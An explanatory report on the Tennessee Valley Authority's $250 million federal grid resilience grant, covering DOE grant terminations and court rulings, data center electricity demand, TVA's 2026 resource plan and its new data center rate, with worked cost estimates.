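The cost of the tie is not public either, but links to SPP can be expensive. Xcel Energy plans to spend $1.2 billion, with $250 million from DOE, to raise the capacity of a link between its Colorado and Texas grids from 210 MW to 700 MW, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Cash from feds will spark $1.2B electric transmission project in eastern Colorado* (2026). The project covers 28 miles of line and costs about twice the budget for all 84 of TVA's projects. It needs costly equipment to convert the power to direct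 current and back because it joins the country's eastern and western grids, which do not run in step. TVA and most of SPP are on the eastern grid and can connect without this equipment.

TVA associated the tie with 800 MW of wind power because SPP has so much of it. Wind farms make up 35,000 MW of SPP's 65,000 MW of generating capacity, according to High Plains Public Radio. When the wind is strong and local demand is low, SPP can have more cheap power than its own customers need. The line would carry electricity from any source, including coal and gas. TVA called the 800 MW wind energy in its release, while DOE called it "new energy supply" in its 2024 description. TVA would still have to buy the power, either under a contract with wind farms or on SPP's market.

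On an ordinary day, the tie would make a modest difference to TVA's supply. Running at full capacity all year, it could deliver about 7 million MWh, or 4 percent of what TVA sold in fiscal 2026. If it carried only power from 800 MW of wind turbines running at an average of 40 percent of capacity, it would deliver about 1.6 percent of those sales.

An 800 MW tie could matter much more in an emergency like the one in December 2022. On December 23 and 24, extreme cold pushed demand on TVA's system above 30,000 MW while some of its coal and gas plants failed. TVA ordered local power companies to cut demand by about 5 percent on the first day and up to 10 percent on the second, which led to rolling blackouts. At 30,000 MW, those cuts come to about 1,500 MW and up to 3,000 MW. A fully loaded 800 MW tie would have covered about half of the first cut and a quarter of the second, making the blackouts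 smaller or shorter but not preventing them. Goggin's conclusion that better connections might have eliminated the need for blackouts therefore depends on more import capacity than this tie would provide.

The tie would also have helped only if SPP had power to sell. Arctic fronts often cross the Plains before they reach Tennessee, so the two regions may not be under the most strain at the same time. Strong winds behind a front can also keep turbines running. But a wide storm can strain both grids at once, and SPP would serve its own customers first. TVA's own lines would also have needed spare capacity to carry the power east from the tie.

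T&D World's report on the October 2026 award mentions neither the tie nor wind. The project's new name, "Resilience Amplified: Multi-Market Grid Interconnection Initiative", suggests some connection to another market is still planned.

### Second feeds, automatic switches and the 94 percent

Most outages begin with damage to a local line rather than a shortage of power. If a substation has only one line and that line fails, customers wait until a crew repairs it. A looped feed adds a second line, so operators can restore service by switching to it. BIC Magazine described another grant in the same round that would provide looped feeds to ten substations in Indiana and Illinois, in an area where tornadoes and other extreme weather are causing more outages. The second line needs enough spare capacity to carry the whole load, which the backup near Pigeon Forge lacked.

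Automatic switches apply the same idea to distribution lines. When a branch touches a wire, a recloser (a circuit breaker that can turn itself back on) cuts the current and restores it a moment later. If the branch has fallen clear, the power stays on. Otherwise, the recloser stays open and sensors locate the damage. Switches on either side of the damage then open, and another switch connects the undamaged section beyond it to a neighboring line. Chattanooga's city utility, which is not a partner in TVA's grant, installed automatic equipment on more than half of its circuits, linked by a fiber-optic network, as described in *Electric Power Board of Chattanooga (EPB)*.

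Suppose a line serves 1,000 customers and a tree breaks it in a stretch that serves 200 of them. If the repair takes three hours, all 1,000 lose power for that long without automatic switches. The switches would restore power to 800 of them within a minute, leaving only 200 to wait for the crew.

How large an improvement this is depends on the measure. Utilities commonly use two:

- **SAIDI**, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the total number of minutes customers spent without power divided by all the customers served.
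- **CAIDI**, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the same total divided by the number of customer interruptions, so it gives the average length of an outage for those who had one.

Both usually leave out interruptions of five minutes or less. In the example, SAIDI falls from 180 minutes to 36, an 80 percent improvement. CAIDI does not change, because the 800 customers with a one-minute interruption are not counted and the other 200 still wait three hours.

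TVA did not say which measure its promised 94 percent reduction uses. If it applies to outage length, a three-hour outage would last about 11 minutes. This is plausible for a substation that gets a second feed and automatic switches, since customers would only have to wait for the switches to operate instead of for a repair.

The effect on the whole region would be much smaller. Suppose a system has five million customers, and the projects reach 50,000 who each lose power for 300 minutes a year, while everyone else loses it for 120 minutes. A 94 percent cut would save each of the 50,000 customers 282 minutes, but the system average would fall from about 122 minutes to 119, or 2.3 percent. The actual effect would depend on how many customers the projects reach and how bad their service is now.

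The estimate may also exclude the worst storms. Utilities often report outage figures without "major event days", when damage is far above normal, so that one hurricane doesn't hide the trend in everyday service. Congress created this grant program mainly for days like those. A second feed helps much less when an ice storm brings down both lines, and automatic switches can't restore customers when every nearby line is damaged.

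## 2025 to mid-2026: federal grid grants under review

When Trump took office in January 2025, he signed the executive order "Unleashing American Energy". PV Tech noted that the order paused payments under the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's 2022 climate law. It also paused payments under the 2021 infrastructure law, which funds GRIP.

In May 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered a case-by-case review of DOE's awards. DOE's program offices could ask recipients for more information, then judge whether a project wasted public money and whether it served national security and Trump's energy goals. A recipient that lost its award had 30 days to appeal. According to the lawyers McDonald, Hantson and colleagues in *Post-Termination Landscape for Department of Energy Grant Projects* (2025), the first awards terminated were from the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which funds large first-of-a-kind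 projects. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, counted 24 awards worth about $3.7 billion in that first batch in *Continued uncertainty* (2026).

### The October 2025 terminations

On October 2, 2025, the second day of a government shutdown, DOE announced that it was terminating 321 awards supporting 223 projects. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025) gave three reasons: the projects did not do enough for the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not repay the taxpayers' investment. Wright said the Biden administration had rushed many awards through in its last months without adequate paperwork. By DOE's count, 26 percent of the terminated awards were made between the election and the inauguration.

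Democrats in Congress called the terminations political. They pointed out that the cuts affected 108 Democratic-held House districts and 28 Republican-held ones, Construction Dive reported. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had posted just before the announcement that the administration would cancel nearly $8 billion in "Green New Scam funding". In a letter to DOE, Rep. Levin's office demanded that the department cite its legal authority for the terminations and provide a written justification for each project.

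DOE has given two incompatible accounts of its decisions. St. John reports in *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants that would fix the grid* that a DOE spokesperson said in July 2026 that politics had played no part. But a DOE lawyer had told a court that the October terminations did not rest on "any programmatic, statutory, cost-reduction or performance-based factor". The lawyer said that all but one of the awards had a recipient or a work site in a state that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and has two Democratic senators. The lawyer's account deserves more weight because it hurt DOE's case.

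### What the courts ruled

The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, and five organizations sued in November 2025. On January 12, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that DOE had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Mehta wrote that a political motive does not automatically make a decision unlawful, but that the government needs a rational reason for treating some recipients differently from others. E&E News' *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states* noted that DOE had spared nearly identical projects in states that voted for Trump, which was one of the facts that counted against it.

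Mehta rejected the plaintiffs' other claim, that DOE had punished political speech, because they lacked standing to bring it. Axios' *Judge sides with blue states against Trump grant cancellations* (2026) noted that the ruling restored only seven awards. In April Mehta also declined to issue a permanent injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*, he found that the plaintiffs had their grants back and could not show an imminent threat of losing them again.

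In June 2026 Mehta restored another 11 grants, in Connecticut, New York and Colorado. Farah and Marshall (2026) reported in *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states* that this time the administration had agreed with the recipients that it ended the awards primarily because they were in blue states. Together the two judgments cover 18 awards, about 6 percent of the October total.

In the statement accompanying DOE's 2026 budget, Congress also told the department not to end or renegotiate an award over a change in priorities without following its own published procedures.

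### How much money was stuck

Recipients also faced problems beyond DOE's terminations. Later in October 2025, another list of about 300 awards circulated in the industry. DOE never issued the list, which included projects in Republican states. Other recipients were on no list but could not get DOE to answer them, sign an agreement or release their next payment.

Several groups have tried to add this up. The DOE Alumni Network, made up of former department officials, published its count in April 2026, using both official and leaked lists. One of its analysts, Tarak Shah, was DOE's chief of staff under Biden, though *DOE revives 18 canceled Biden-era projects* (Marshall, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan. Emlyn Bottomley, a consultant who held a post in Biden's Labor Department, instead tracked federal spending on the grid.

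| Who counted | What they counted | Awards | Federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Terminations announced in October 2025 | 321 | $7.56 billion |
| DOE Alumni Network | Terminations announced since January 2025 | 356 | $12.5 billion |
| DOE Alumni Network | Awards threatened with termination | 303 | $12.2 billion |
| CATF | Awards on DOE's 2025 lists, official or not | Nearly 650 | About $23 billion |
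| Bottomley | Grid awards with stalled funding or less time to finish | Not given | $9.1 billion of $11.4 billion |

DOE's dollar figure is lower partly because it seems to exclude money already spent. The EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE’s October Award Cancellations* estimated that recipients of the October awards had yet to receive $7.6 billion, almost exactly the "savings" DOE announced. The foundation also found that 165 of the 321 awards were already due to end in 2025, so the number of awards is a poor guide to how much work stopped.

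By April 2026, DOE had formally withdrawn funds from only 30 of the projects whose terminations it had announced, Latitude Media reported. Those 30 accounted for less than 4 percent of the money on the termination lists. Recipients could not spend the rest, and DOE could not easily use it for anything else.

This helps explain why Bottomley counted only $400 million in canceled grants, even though DOE had terminated a single California grant worth $630.6 million. Bottomley must have put some announced terminations in the "at risk" group, which totaled $9.1 billion. Another $1.3 billion was unpaid but showed no sign of trouble. That leaves about $600 million, which DOE had presumably paid out. The $9.1 billion estimate is best read as the amount of grid money that recipients could not count on, and it covers more than GRIP.

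In April 2026 DOE sent Congress a list of 1,951 awards that it planned to "retain" or "modify". They included 86 from its Grid Deployment Office, worth $3.4 billion. Thirteen were GRIP grants that DOE had terminated in October. The list did not show which awards DOE would change, or how. It also left out 364 of the awards on the 2025 lists. The Alumni Network found that at least 247 of the listed awards were already closing out.

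Wright told Congress that DOE had nearly finished reviewing more than 20,000 grants and that over 80 percent of recipients could keep their awards, some with changes, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Eighty percent of 20,000 is 16,000, about eight times the number of awards on the list. Wright may have been counting many small or routine grants that were never in doubt. If so, the percentage is a poor guide to the prospects of a large grid project.

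### Three grid grants

The California Energy Commission had the largest grant in the program, $630.6 million. It planned to put advanced conductors on more than 100 miles of high-voltage line, which would have saved an estimated $200 million through better energy efficiency. DOE terminated the grant in October 2025 before paying any of it. A year later, DOE made this kind of work, known as reconductoring, the focus of its SPARK grants, so it is unlikely to have objected to the technology.

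In Wisconsin, Alliant Energy had a $50 million grant for equipment to locate and isolate faults on 140 circuits in disadvantaged and tribal communities. It expected the equipment to reduce outages there by up to half. DOE terminated this grant in October too, and Alliant withdrew from the process the following April. The company told St. John that the grant had required a large investment of its own, and that it was still pursuing many of the same goals under a ten-year plan, but with no set timeline. Losing a grant can give a company a reason to drop its matching investment as well, if it has other uses for the money.

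Portland General Electric in Oregon lost a $50 million grant for computing devices at the edge of its grid, after receiving $1.2 million. By August 2026 it had learned that DOE might reinstate the award, but it was unsure whether to accept it, citing the risk of "additional and changing demands by the DOE" as the administration's priorities changed. The utility was still negotiating over a $250 million grant, the same size as TVA's, for a transmission line with the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs. Canary Media's *Trump admin targets blue-state grants meant to ease US electricity woes* had listed that grant among those DOE meant to end.

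### What delay costs a utility

Utilities that have started work have the most to lose from a cancellation, because DOE reimburses them only after they spend the money. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District won a $50 million grant in 2023 for smart meters and grid devices. It had received almost $33 million when DOE canceled the grant on October 10, 2025, and it has not been reimbursed for spending after that date. It is continuing the work at its customers' expense.

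The sums can be significant for a small utility. If a cooperative with 20,000 customers built the $10 million substation from the earlier example, the loan would add about $1.50 a month to each customer's bill with DOE reimbursing 43 percent of the cost, and about $2.70 without the reimbursement. Even a one-year delay in reimbursement would cost the cooperative about $210,000 in interest on the missing $4.3 million, at the 4.875 percent that TVA paid on its bonds.

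A utility that has not started can wait, but construction prices may rise while the grant stays the same. If a set of projects costs $581 million, with $250 million from DOE, and prices rise 5 percent a year, the projects will cost about $641 million after two years. The utility's share will rise 18 percent, from $331 million to $391 million, because the grant does not cover any of the extra cost.

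Waiting also leaves customers with the old equipment. But a utility that goes ahead without the grant may spend money that DOE will later refuse to reimburse, since federal grants generally cover costs from before an agreement only with permission. Going ahead would also weaken the utility's claim that it needs the grant to do the work, and that need is one of the conditions for this type of GRIP grant.

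While a grant is under review, engineers and contractors move on to other jobs, and a city council that set aside matching funds may want to spend the money on something else. DOE also lost many of the people who managed its grants, and Latitude Media questioned whether the department's offices could handle the remaining projects.

### Where TVA's grant stood

The clearest signs of activity on TVA's grant are two environmental reviews from spring 2026. NETL, a DOE laboratory that manages many of the department's grants, lists them under April 2 with TVA as the main recipient. The partners are the city utilities of Amory and Aberdeen, Mississippi, which both belong to the coalition TVA named in October 2024. The list gives no award number, so the connection to the $250 million grant is likely but not certain.

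Both reviews are "categorical exclusions", meaning DOE considers the work a type that normally does no significant environmental harm and does not need a longer study. DOE's *CX-035784* (2026) covers two projects in Aberdeen. The utility would replace the control house, cabling and protective relays at a substation and build a 4.3-mile, 13-kilovolt line to an industrial park. DOE's *CX-035783* (2026), which appears to be the Amory review, covers a similar line between two substations. About 1.4 miles would be new, and the other 3 miles would reuse the route of a disused 46-kilovolt line.

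Each of the two new lines could carry up to about 35 MW, close to the average of about 30 MW for the 84 projects. Two lines are a small sample, but they are consistent with DOE having reached its 2.5 GW by adding up the ratings of many short local lines.

An environmental clearance allows work to go ahead but does not commit DOE to pay for it. T&D World reported that TVA still did not have final terms when DOE announced the project again in October 2026, two years after selecting it.

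It is less clear what happened to the grant during the review. Of the eight states in the project, only Virginia both voted for Harris and has two Democratic senators, so TVA was not an obvious target in October 2025. The accounts of the lists by CATF, St. John and Latitude Media do not mention TVA, but they name only a few of the hundreds of awards, so the omission is not evidence that DOE spared TVA. DOE could also have delayed an unsigned grant without terminating anything. Neither the environmental reviews nor the October 2026 announcement shows whether TVA had received any of the money.

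## 2025 to August 2026: data centers on TVA's system and the rate they pay

TVA applied for the grant in April 2024, when very large customers were still new to its system. Until a few years ago, a new customer seldom asked for more than 25 megawatts, according to a story on Yahoo. Wes Kelley, who runs Huntsville's city utility, told the city council in early 2026 that data centers had made up about 1 percent of TVA's industrial demand six years earlier. Axios' *Data center demand gut-check* (2026) reported that they made up 18 percent by the start of 2026 and that TVA expected that figure to double by 2030.

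Data centers made up 10 percent of TVA's load in 2025, according to WKMS's *TVA will consider a new electricity rate for data centers this week*. At TVA's fiscal 2026 sales, that would be an average of about 1,960 MW. Nashville Scene reported a Tennessee think tank's lower estimate of 9.15 million MWh a year, 7.2 times as much as five years before. That estimate is about 5 percent of TVA's sales. (The newspaper printed 9.15 megawatt-hours, but its comparison with 661,000 homes is only correct if the figure is in millions.) The think tank may have counted only Tennessee, which would leave out the Google and Meta data centers in northern Alabama.

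### Requests and what gets built

By July 2025, data centers had asked TVA for 11 GW. TVA's total supply is about 38 GW, and its highest demand in 2026 was 33.27 GW, on September 3, according to Thunder 1320's *TVA Sets Multiple All‑Time Power Demand Records During Historic September Heat Dome*. If those data centers had also been drawing the full 11 GW that day, demand would have passed 44 GW, more than TVA could supply.

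Requests like these usually exceed what gets built. A developer choosing a site may ask several utilities for power for the same building, and only one of them will serve it. Some developers apply before they have a tenant or financing, because a place in the queue costs little compared with the project. Those who do build tend to request the most power the finished campus could draw, then take years to fill it with computers. If half of the 11 GW never gets built and the rest draws 70 percent of the power requested, TVA would need to supply about 3.9 GW.

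TVA's own forecast, from February 2026, is lower still, with load growing by about 2 percent a year for five years, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. That comes to about 10 percent, or roughly 2,000 MW of average demand. If data centers, which make up 10 percent of TVA's load, doubled their demand, they would account for all of that growth.

Growth has been slower than forecast. In the nine months to June 2026, TVA sold 1,244 million kilowatt-hours more than in the same period a year earlier, an increase of 1 percent, and attributed most of it to data processing and web hosting. The increase averages about 190 MW, or the demand of one or two large data centers. Data centers' electricity use may have grown by more than this if other customers used less.

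TVA has to decide what to build before it knows which customers will arrive, because plants and lines take years to build. If it builds for requests that fall through, its other customers pay for the unused equipment. If it builds too little, it has to turn customers away, buy expensive power or risk shortages.

### xAI in Memphis

The best-known data centers in TVA's territory belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports now call SpaceXAI. Its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis runs the Grok chatbot. Nashville Scene, citing DOE data, reported 1,000 MW or more of data centers in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and under 25 MW in Davidson County, which includes Nashville.

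TVA supplies only part of xAI's power. TVA's board approved 150 MW for the Memphis site through the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. Techstrong IT reported that TVA agreed in August 2026 to serve xAI directly, shortly after creating the new data center rate. xAI had requested 100 MW for two facilities, Macrohard and Minihard. The approved and requested amounts total 250 MW. WKMS reported that the campus has at least 2 GW of power, most of it from gas turbines. xAI is also building a permanent 1.2 GW power plant.

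A data center that generates its own power puts less load on TVA's lines than its size suggests. But its owner may still want the grid as a backup, and TVA would need spare plants and lines to provide that. If xAI moved half of a 2 GW campus onto the grid, the added load would be about five times the growth in TVA's average sales over the nine months to June.

### The 2026 resource plan

TVA's long-term plan for meeting demand is called the Integrated Resource Plan. TVA released a draft in 2024 and prepared a final version in 2025, but the board lacked a quorum to act because Trump had fired several members, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press article *TVA plans "supercharged" growth, maybe divergence from Trump climate policy*. TVA then updated its assumptions, and Hunter Reed, who managed the plan, told TVA's outside advisers that the demand forecast had risen broadly, particularly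 because of industry and data centers.

The public had until July 22, 2026, to comment on the new version, according to TVA's *2026 Integrated Resource Plan*. A new board, made up mostly of Trump's nominees, approved it on August 20.

The plan combines three scenarios with three strategies. A scenario describes conditions TVA doesn't control, such as how fast demand grows, and a strategy is an approach TVA could take. For each of the nine combinations, TVA worked out a portfolio of power plants that would meet demand. The earlier version had 30 portfolios, according to 256 Today's *TVA revises long-term power plan as rising demand reshapes energy strategy*.

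TVA concluded that the region would need between 11 and 32 GW of additional generating capacity by 2040. The low end is 29 percent of its current supply and the high end is 84 percent. Three things probably account for most of that range:

- In TVA's baseline forecast, demand grows by about 16 percent by 2040. Its high-growth scenario assumes continued economic development, and data centers are the part of that growth that is hardest to predict.
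- TVA has to replace any old plants that it closes. It has postponed closing its last four coal plants, which reduces how much new capacity it needs for now.
- A megawatt of one kind of plant isn't equivalent to a megawatt of another. A solar farm produces nothing before sunrise on a cold winter morning, when TVA's demand can peak, so a portfolio with more solar needs more total capacity or batteries.

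Baseline growth alone can't account for even the low end of the range, 11 GW. Sixteen percent of the 2026 peak is about 5.3 GW, or about 6.4 GW with an extra 20 percent in reserve for breakdowns. At least 4.6 GW must therefore have some other purpose, such as replacing old plants. WHQR's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* reported a similar range, 9 to 33 GW, as growth in load. That is hard to reconcile with the baseline forecast, since 9 GW would raise peak demand by 27 percent.

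The new plan also weakens part of the case for the 84 projects, which TVA promoted in 2024 as a way to bring in wind power and connect solar farms. According to WHQR, the 2026 plan drops all of TVA's planned investment in wind and most of its already limited investment in solar, and concentrates on coal, gas and nuclear power. TVA could still buy wind power over a western tie, and private developers could still build solar, but new lines are now more likely to carry power from gas plants. WPLN, the Nashville radio station that produced the WKMS reports, found that TVA was planning to build or expand more than a dozen gas plants by 2031, and reported that the plan may let TVA double or triple its gas capacity.

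### The budget

The board approved the fiscal 2027 budget at the same meeting. TVA plans to spend more than $13 billion through fiscal 2029, including more than $1 billion a year on its existing plants and transmission system. It did not give a separate figure for transmission. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy put the three-year total at $13.5 billion.

Thirteen billion dollars over three years averages about $4.3 billion a year, which does not mean that spending is speeding up. TVA spent $4.927 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2026 and expects to spend $4.205 billion in fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes. Even if TVA paid all of the recipients' $331 million share of the grant projects, that would be about 2.5 percent of the three-year total.

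If TVA borrowed the full $13 billion on the loan terms used earlier (4.875 percent over 30 years), it would repay about $834 million a year. Spread evenly over current sales, that would add about $4.85 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. If data centers increased TVA's sales by 10 percent, the added charge would fall to about $4.40. Households would pay less than that if data centers covered more than an even share, and more if TVA built for data centers that never opened.

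### The data center rate

TVA had started work on a separate rate for data centers before 2026. It shelved the idea when its board lost the quorum it needed to create a new class of customer, according to Knox News' *TVA could raise data centers' rates*. Data centers kept paying the same rates as manufacturers. In February 2026, Don Moul, then TVA's chief executive, said the board would consider "electric rate fairness" to keep new users from pushing up prices for families and other industries, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026).

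The board approved the new rate on August 20. The fullest account of its terms is in 256 Today's *TVA board approves higher power rates for data centers*:

- The rate took effect on October 1, 2026, for new and existing data centers. It has four categories, based on how much power the customer contracts for.
- TVA expects the average data center's bill to rise by about 10 percent, phased in over three fiscal years.
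- New or expanding data centers with loads above 5 MW also pay a "capacity commitment charge" of about $1.5 million per megawatt, over three to five years.

Existing manufacturers with loads above 5 MW can sign contracts that keep their current rate structure for a period, Nashville Scene reported. The board also changed its policy so that TVA can time the connection of customers above 100 MW to match its available capacity. Techstrong IT reported that large data centers would have to pay for the transmission and other infrastructure needed to serve them. TVA's announcement of the rate does not mention a minimum bill, a minimum contract length or a fee for leaving early, though its contracts with individual customers may include them.

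### What a 100 MW data center would pay

The 10 percent increase drew most of the attention, but for a new data center the capacity charge is much larger. Suppose a data center contracts for 100 MW and uses 85 MW on average. Over a year it would use about 745,000 MWh. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour under the old rate, its bill would be about $45 million. (TVA's average revenue from all customers is 8.3 cents, but large industrial customers usually pay less.)

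The table assumes that the capacity charge applies to all 100 MW, that the customer pays it in five equal installments, and that TVA doesn't credit it against later bills. It includes the full 10 percent increase, although TVA is phasing it in.

| Cost per year | Existing data center | New data center, first five years | New data center, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the old rate | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |
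| 10 percent increase | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Capacity charge | None | $30 million | None |
| Total | $49.5 million | $79.5 million | $49.5 million |

The charge is $150 million, equal to the extra amount the customer would pay over 33 years under the 10 percent increase. Paying it over three years would more than double the customer's annual bill for those years. If TVA exempts the first 5 MW, the charge falls to $142.5 million. The charge adds about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour when averaged over 20 years of operation.

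A successful AI company could afford this charge. WKMS reported that xAI leased about 15 percent of its computing power to Anthropic, another AI company, for $15 billion a year. If 15 percent of the computing uses 15 percent of the power on a 2 GW campus, the lease brings in about $50 million a year per megawatt. The new data center in the example pays about $0.8 million per megawatt. A developer with no tenant, however, would have good reason to withdraw a doubtful request rather than commit $150 million. The charge could therefore make TVA's forecasts more accurate as well as raise money, especially if TVA collects the first payment before it starts building.

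### Whether the rate protects households

TVA argues that data centers now pay what it costs to serve them. Tom Rice, its chief financial officer, told the board that the rate would keep prices low for existing customers by making data centers pay for the additions and upgrades "required to serve their loads." TVA also pointed out that it had signed the White House pledge on data center costs, and it left residential rates unchanged. Scott Brooks, a TVA spokesperson, told WHQR that TVA welcomes economic development, but not at the expense of people who pay power bills.

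Data centers can also lower other customers' bills. They use power at a steady rate, so they buy a lot of electricity for each megawatt of generating and transmission capacity that TVA has to provide. If a data center pays more than it adds to TVA's costs, the surplus helps pay for equipment that everyone uses.

TVA's recent profits are weak evidence that this is happening. DiGangi (2026), in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income*, attributed the $220 million increase over the first nine months of fiscal 2026 largely to data centers, and TVA also gave higher revenue as the main cause. According to TVA's accounts, revenue rose by $279 million, but spending on fuel and purchased power rose by $253 million, leaving $26 million. Interest costs rose by $53 million. The increase in net income came mostly from a $76 million drop in operating and maintenance costs, due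 mainly to tax credits, and a $171 million drop in taxes, depreciation and other expenses. Part of the fall in depreciation came from a longer license for TVA's Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Data centers may have contributed more than $26 million if revenue from other customers fell, but the accounts do not show a $220 million gain from selling power to data centers.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy objected to the rate on the day of the vote. In *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026), the group complained that the public had seen only one slide with seven bullet points. It asked how TVA defines a data center, how long customers must commit to stay, what they owe if they leave early, and whether TVA had done a cost-of-service study. Such a study divides a utility's costs among its customer classes, and outsiders can use it to check whether one class is subsidizing another. WKMS reported that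 TVA "did not show its math" at the two-hour meeting. According to 256 Today, the directors said little about the rate, though one asked Rice to highlight TVA's support for the pledge.

The group also wants an 18-month moratorium on new large data centers in Tennessee and three other states, but the documents it is asking for are ordinary. Without them, no one outside TVA can tell whether 10 percent is too little, too much or about right.

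Stephen Smith, the group's executive director, told WHQR that charging data centers 10 percent more did not guarantee that costs wouldn't spread to other customers. His objection is stronger for existing data centers than for new ones. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 10 percent increase on a tenth of TVA's sales would raise about $103 million a year, or an eighth of the $834 million needed each year to repay $13 billion. The capacity charge could raise far more. If data centers added another 2,000 MW by 2030, it would bring in about $3 billion, on top of what they paid for electricity.

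The group also warned that TVA could build equipment to last 50 years for a data center that closes after five. The capacity charge reduces this risk but does not remove it. TVA's budget gives an idea of the amounts involved. If about $10 billion of the $13 billion goes to expansion and pays for the 4,120 MW of plants under construction, each megawatt costs about $2.4 million. This estimate is rough because TVA has already spent money on those plants and some of the $10 billion will go to other projects.

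On that basis, TVA would spend $240 million on plants for a 100 MW data center. If it borrowed the money on the same 30-year terms and the data center closed after five years, TVA would still owe about $220 million. If TVA had used each capacity charge payment to pay down the loan, it would owe about $55 million. It could also sell the power to someone else, so one closure in a growing region might cost other customers nothing. The greater danger is a slump in the AI industry that closes many data centers at once, when few new customers would want the power.

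These sums leave out the grid. The group asked whether data centers would pay for transmission upgrades or only for the facilities that connect them, which matters most for projects like the 84 in the grant. Rice's phrase, "required to serve their loads", clearly covers a line to a single data center. It is less clear how TVA would apply it to a shared line that a data center fills sooner than expected, or to one that a federal grant has already helped upgrade.

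ThinkTennessee (2026), the think tank that estimated the data centers' consumption, had recommended before the vote that large data centers pay for the transmission and distribution built to serve them. It also wanted TVA to make flexible service the standard, meaning data centers would cut or shift their use when the grid was under strain. This could save more than any change in how TVA divides costs, because a data center that halves its demand during the few busiest hours of the year needs fewer new power lines and plants.

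In *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*, DiGangi (2026) reported the agreement on November 24, three months after the vote. Capacity charges alone would reach $1.7 billion on about 1,130 MW of new demand, though a deal of that value could include other payments. Earlier that month, TVA had reported that its net income for fiscal 2026 rose 56 percent and said the stronger earnings would support reinvestment in the system, according to EconoTimes. Shober, who opposes rushing an increase in TVA's debt limit, pointed out that TVA had taken in far more money than it expected.

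## September to December 2026: the $581 million announcement

TVA's grant drew public attention again just after DOE had chosen TVA for a newer one. On March 12, 2026, DOE invited applications for SPARK, which offered about $1.9 billion for getting more power through existing lines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $1.9B Investment in Critical Grid Infrastructure* (2026) presented SPARK as a continuation of GRIP that would favor quick work on land utilities already control. Applicants had three weeks to submit a concept paper and until May 20 for a full application.

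DOE announced its choices on September 24. According to its *Energy Department Announces Speed to Power Investments Across 26 States* (2026), 31 projects will share the $1.9 billion, and the recipients will add $3.35 billion. They plan to rewire or rebuild more than 1,500 miles of line. They will also install grid-enhancing technologies, such as weather sensors and devices that steer power away from crowded lines, across nearly 21,000 miles.

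TVA's part is a $159.7 million project to upgrade about 125 miles of line in Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina with advanced conductors and grid-management technology. The federal share is about $80 million. DOE expects the project to add about 1,900 MW of transmission capacity. It hasn't named the lines, but the figure is plausible. Doubling the capacity of the 161 kV line in the earlier example would add 279 MW, so adding 1,900 MW would take about seven such lines, averaging about 18 miles each over the 125 miles.

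Energy Secretary Chris Wright promoted the grants that day at a utility's site in Allentown, Pennsylvania. He said work should begin right away and hoped some of the improvements would be in place before winter, KSL reported. He did not know whether the projects would have gone ahead without federal money. Many had been under consideration before DOE offered the grants, he said, but the recipients hadn't "quite pulled the trigger".

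### The October 13 announcement

Less than three weeks later, DOE announced its plan to support TVA's 84 transmission and distribution projects. The date, October 13, was two years to the day after Biden had announced the same-sized grant in Florida. The Department of Energy gave these figures:

- The total is about $581 million, with $250 million from the federal government and about $331 million in "applicant cost-share funding".
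- The projects would add about 2.5 GW of grid capacity in eight states.
- They would help supply 2.58 million families and businesses.
- They would support about 800 jobs.

None of this is final until DOE and the recipients sign agreements and complete the required reviews. DOE could still fund fewer than 84 projects or pay less than $250 million.

Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly blamed "years of misguided energy policies under the previous administration" for leaving the grid weaker than it should be. He said the investments would reduce congestion, make better use of existing lines and lower costs for ratepayers. He did not mention that the previous administration had selected TVA for a grant to do this work. Biden was president for about three months of the two years between the announcements, and Trump for the other 21.

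Katie Jereza, who heads DOE's Office of Electricity, said that "America's electric grid cannot become a roadblock to economic growth" and that TVA and local utilities would together reduce outages and deliver more power where customers need it. Neither official mentioned data centers or AI, and DOE did not quote anyone from TVA.

DOE's count of 2.58 million customers must include those who depend on the wider transmission network, because TVA's partners are mostly small-town utilities and cannot serve that many. If most of the 2.58 million are households of two or three people, they make up more than half of the 10 million people TVA supplies. Most customers on the wider network would not see any work on their own street.

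The customer figure may also be out of date. In June 2024, TVA said its application would directly help "over 2.5 million customers", according to Thunder 1320's *TVA, Partners Seek $350 Million in DOE Grant Funding*. That application covered 141 projects. Neither the customer figure nor the jobs estimate fell when the number of projects dropped to 84.

### Whether it is the same award

DOE did not mention the 2024 selection in its October 2026 release. It said instead that the award "builds on" TVA's selection for SPARK, which makes the older grant look like the newer one. TVA's Federal Funding Office says on its website that it secured a GRIP award in 2024, but does not connect that award to the 2026 announcement. No public document from either organization appears to state that the 2024 award and the one announced in 2026 are the same.

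The October 2026 award is almost certainly the grant for which DOE selected TVA in the second round of GRIP. GRIP had two rounds before SPARK, according to DOE's March notice for SPARK, and DOE lists the October award separately from SPARK. TVA did not lead a grant in the first round and was selected for only one in the second. The details also match closely. The table's 2024 column comes from TVA's release, as printed by Quad Cities Daily, and DOE's description in BIC Magazine's *doe announces additional 2b to protect the grid*.

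| | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Multi Market Interconnection and Resilience | Resilience Amplified: Multi-Market Grid Interconnection Initiative |
| Program | GRIP | GRIP |
| Federal money | Up to $250 million | $250 million |
| Recipients' share | Not given | About $331 million |
| Projects | 84 | 84 |
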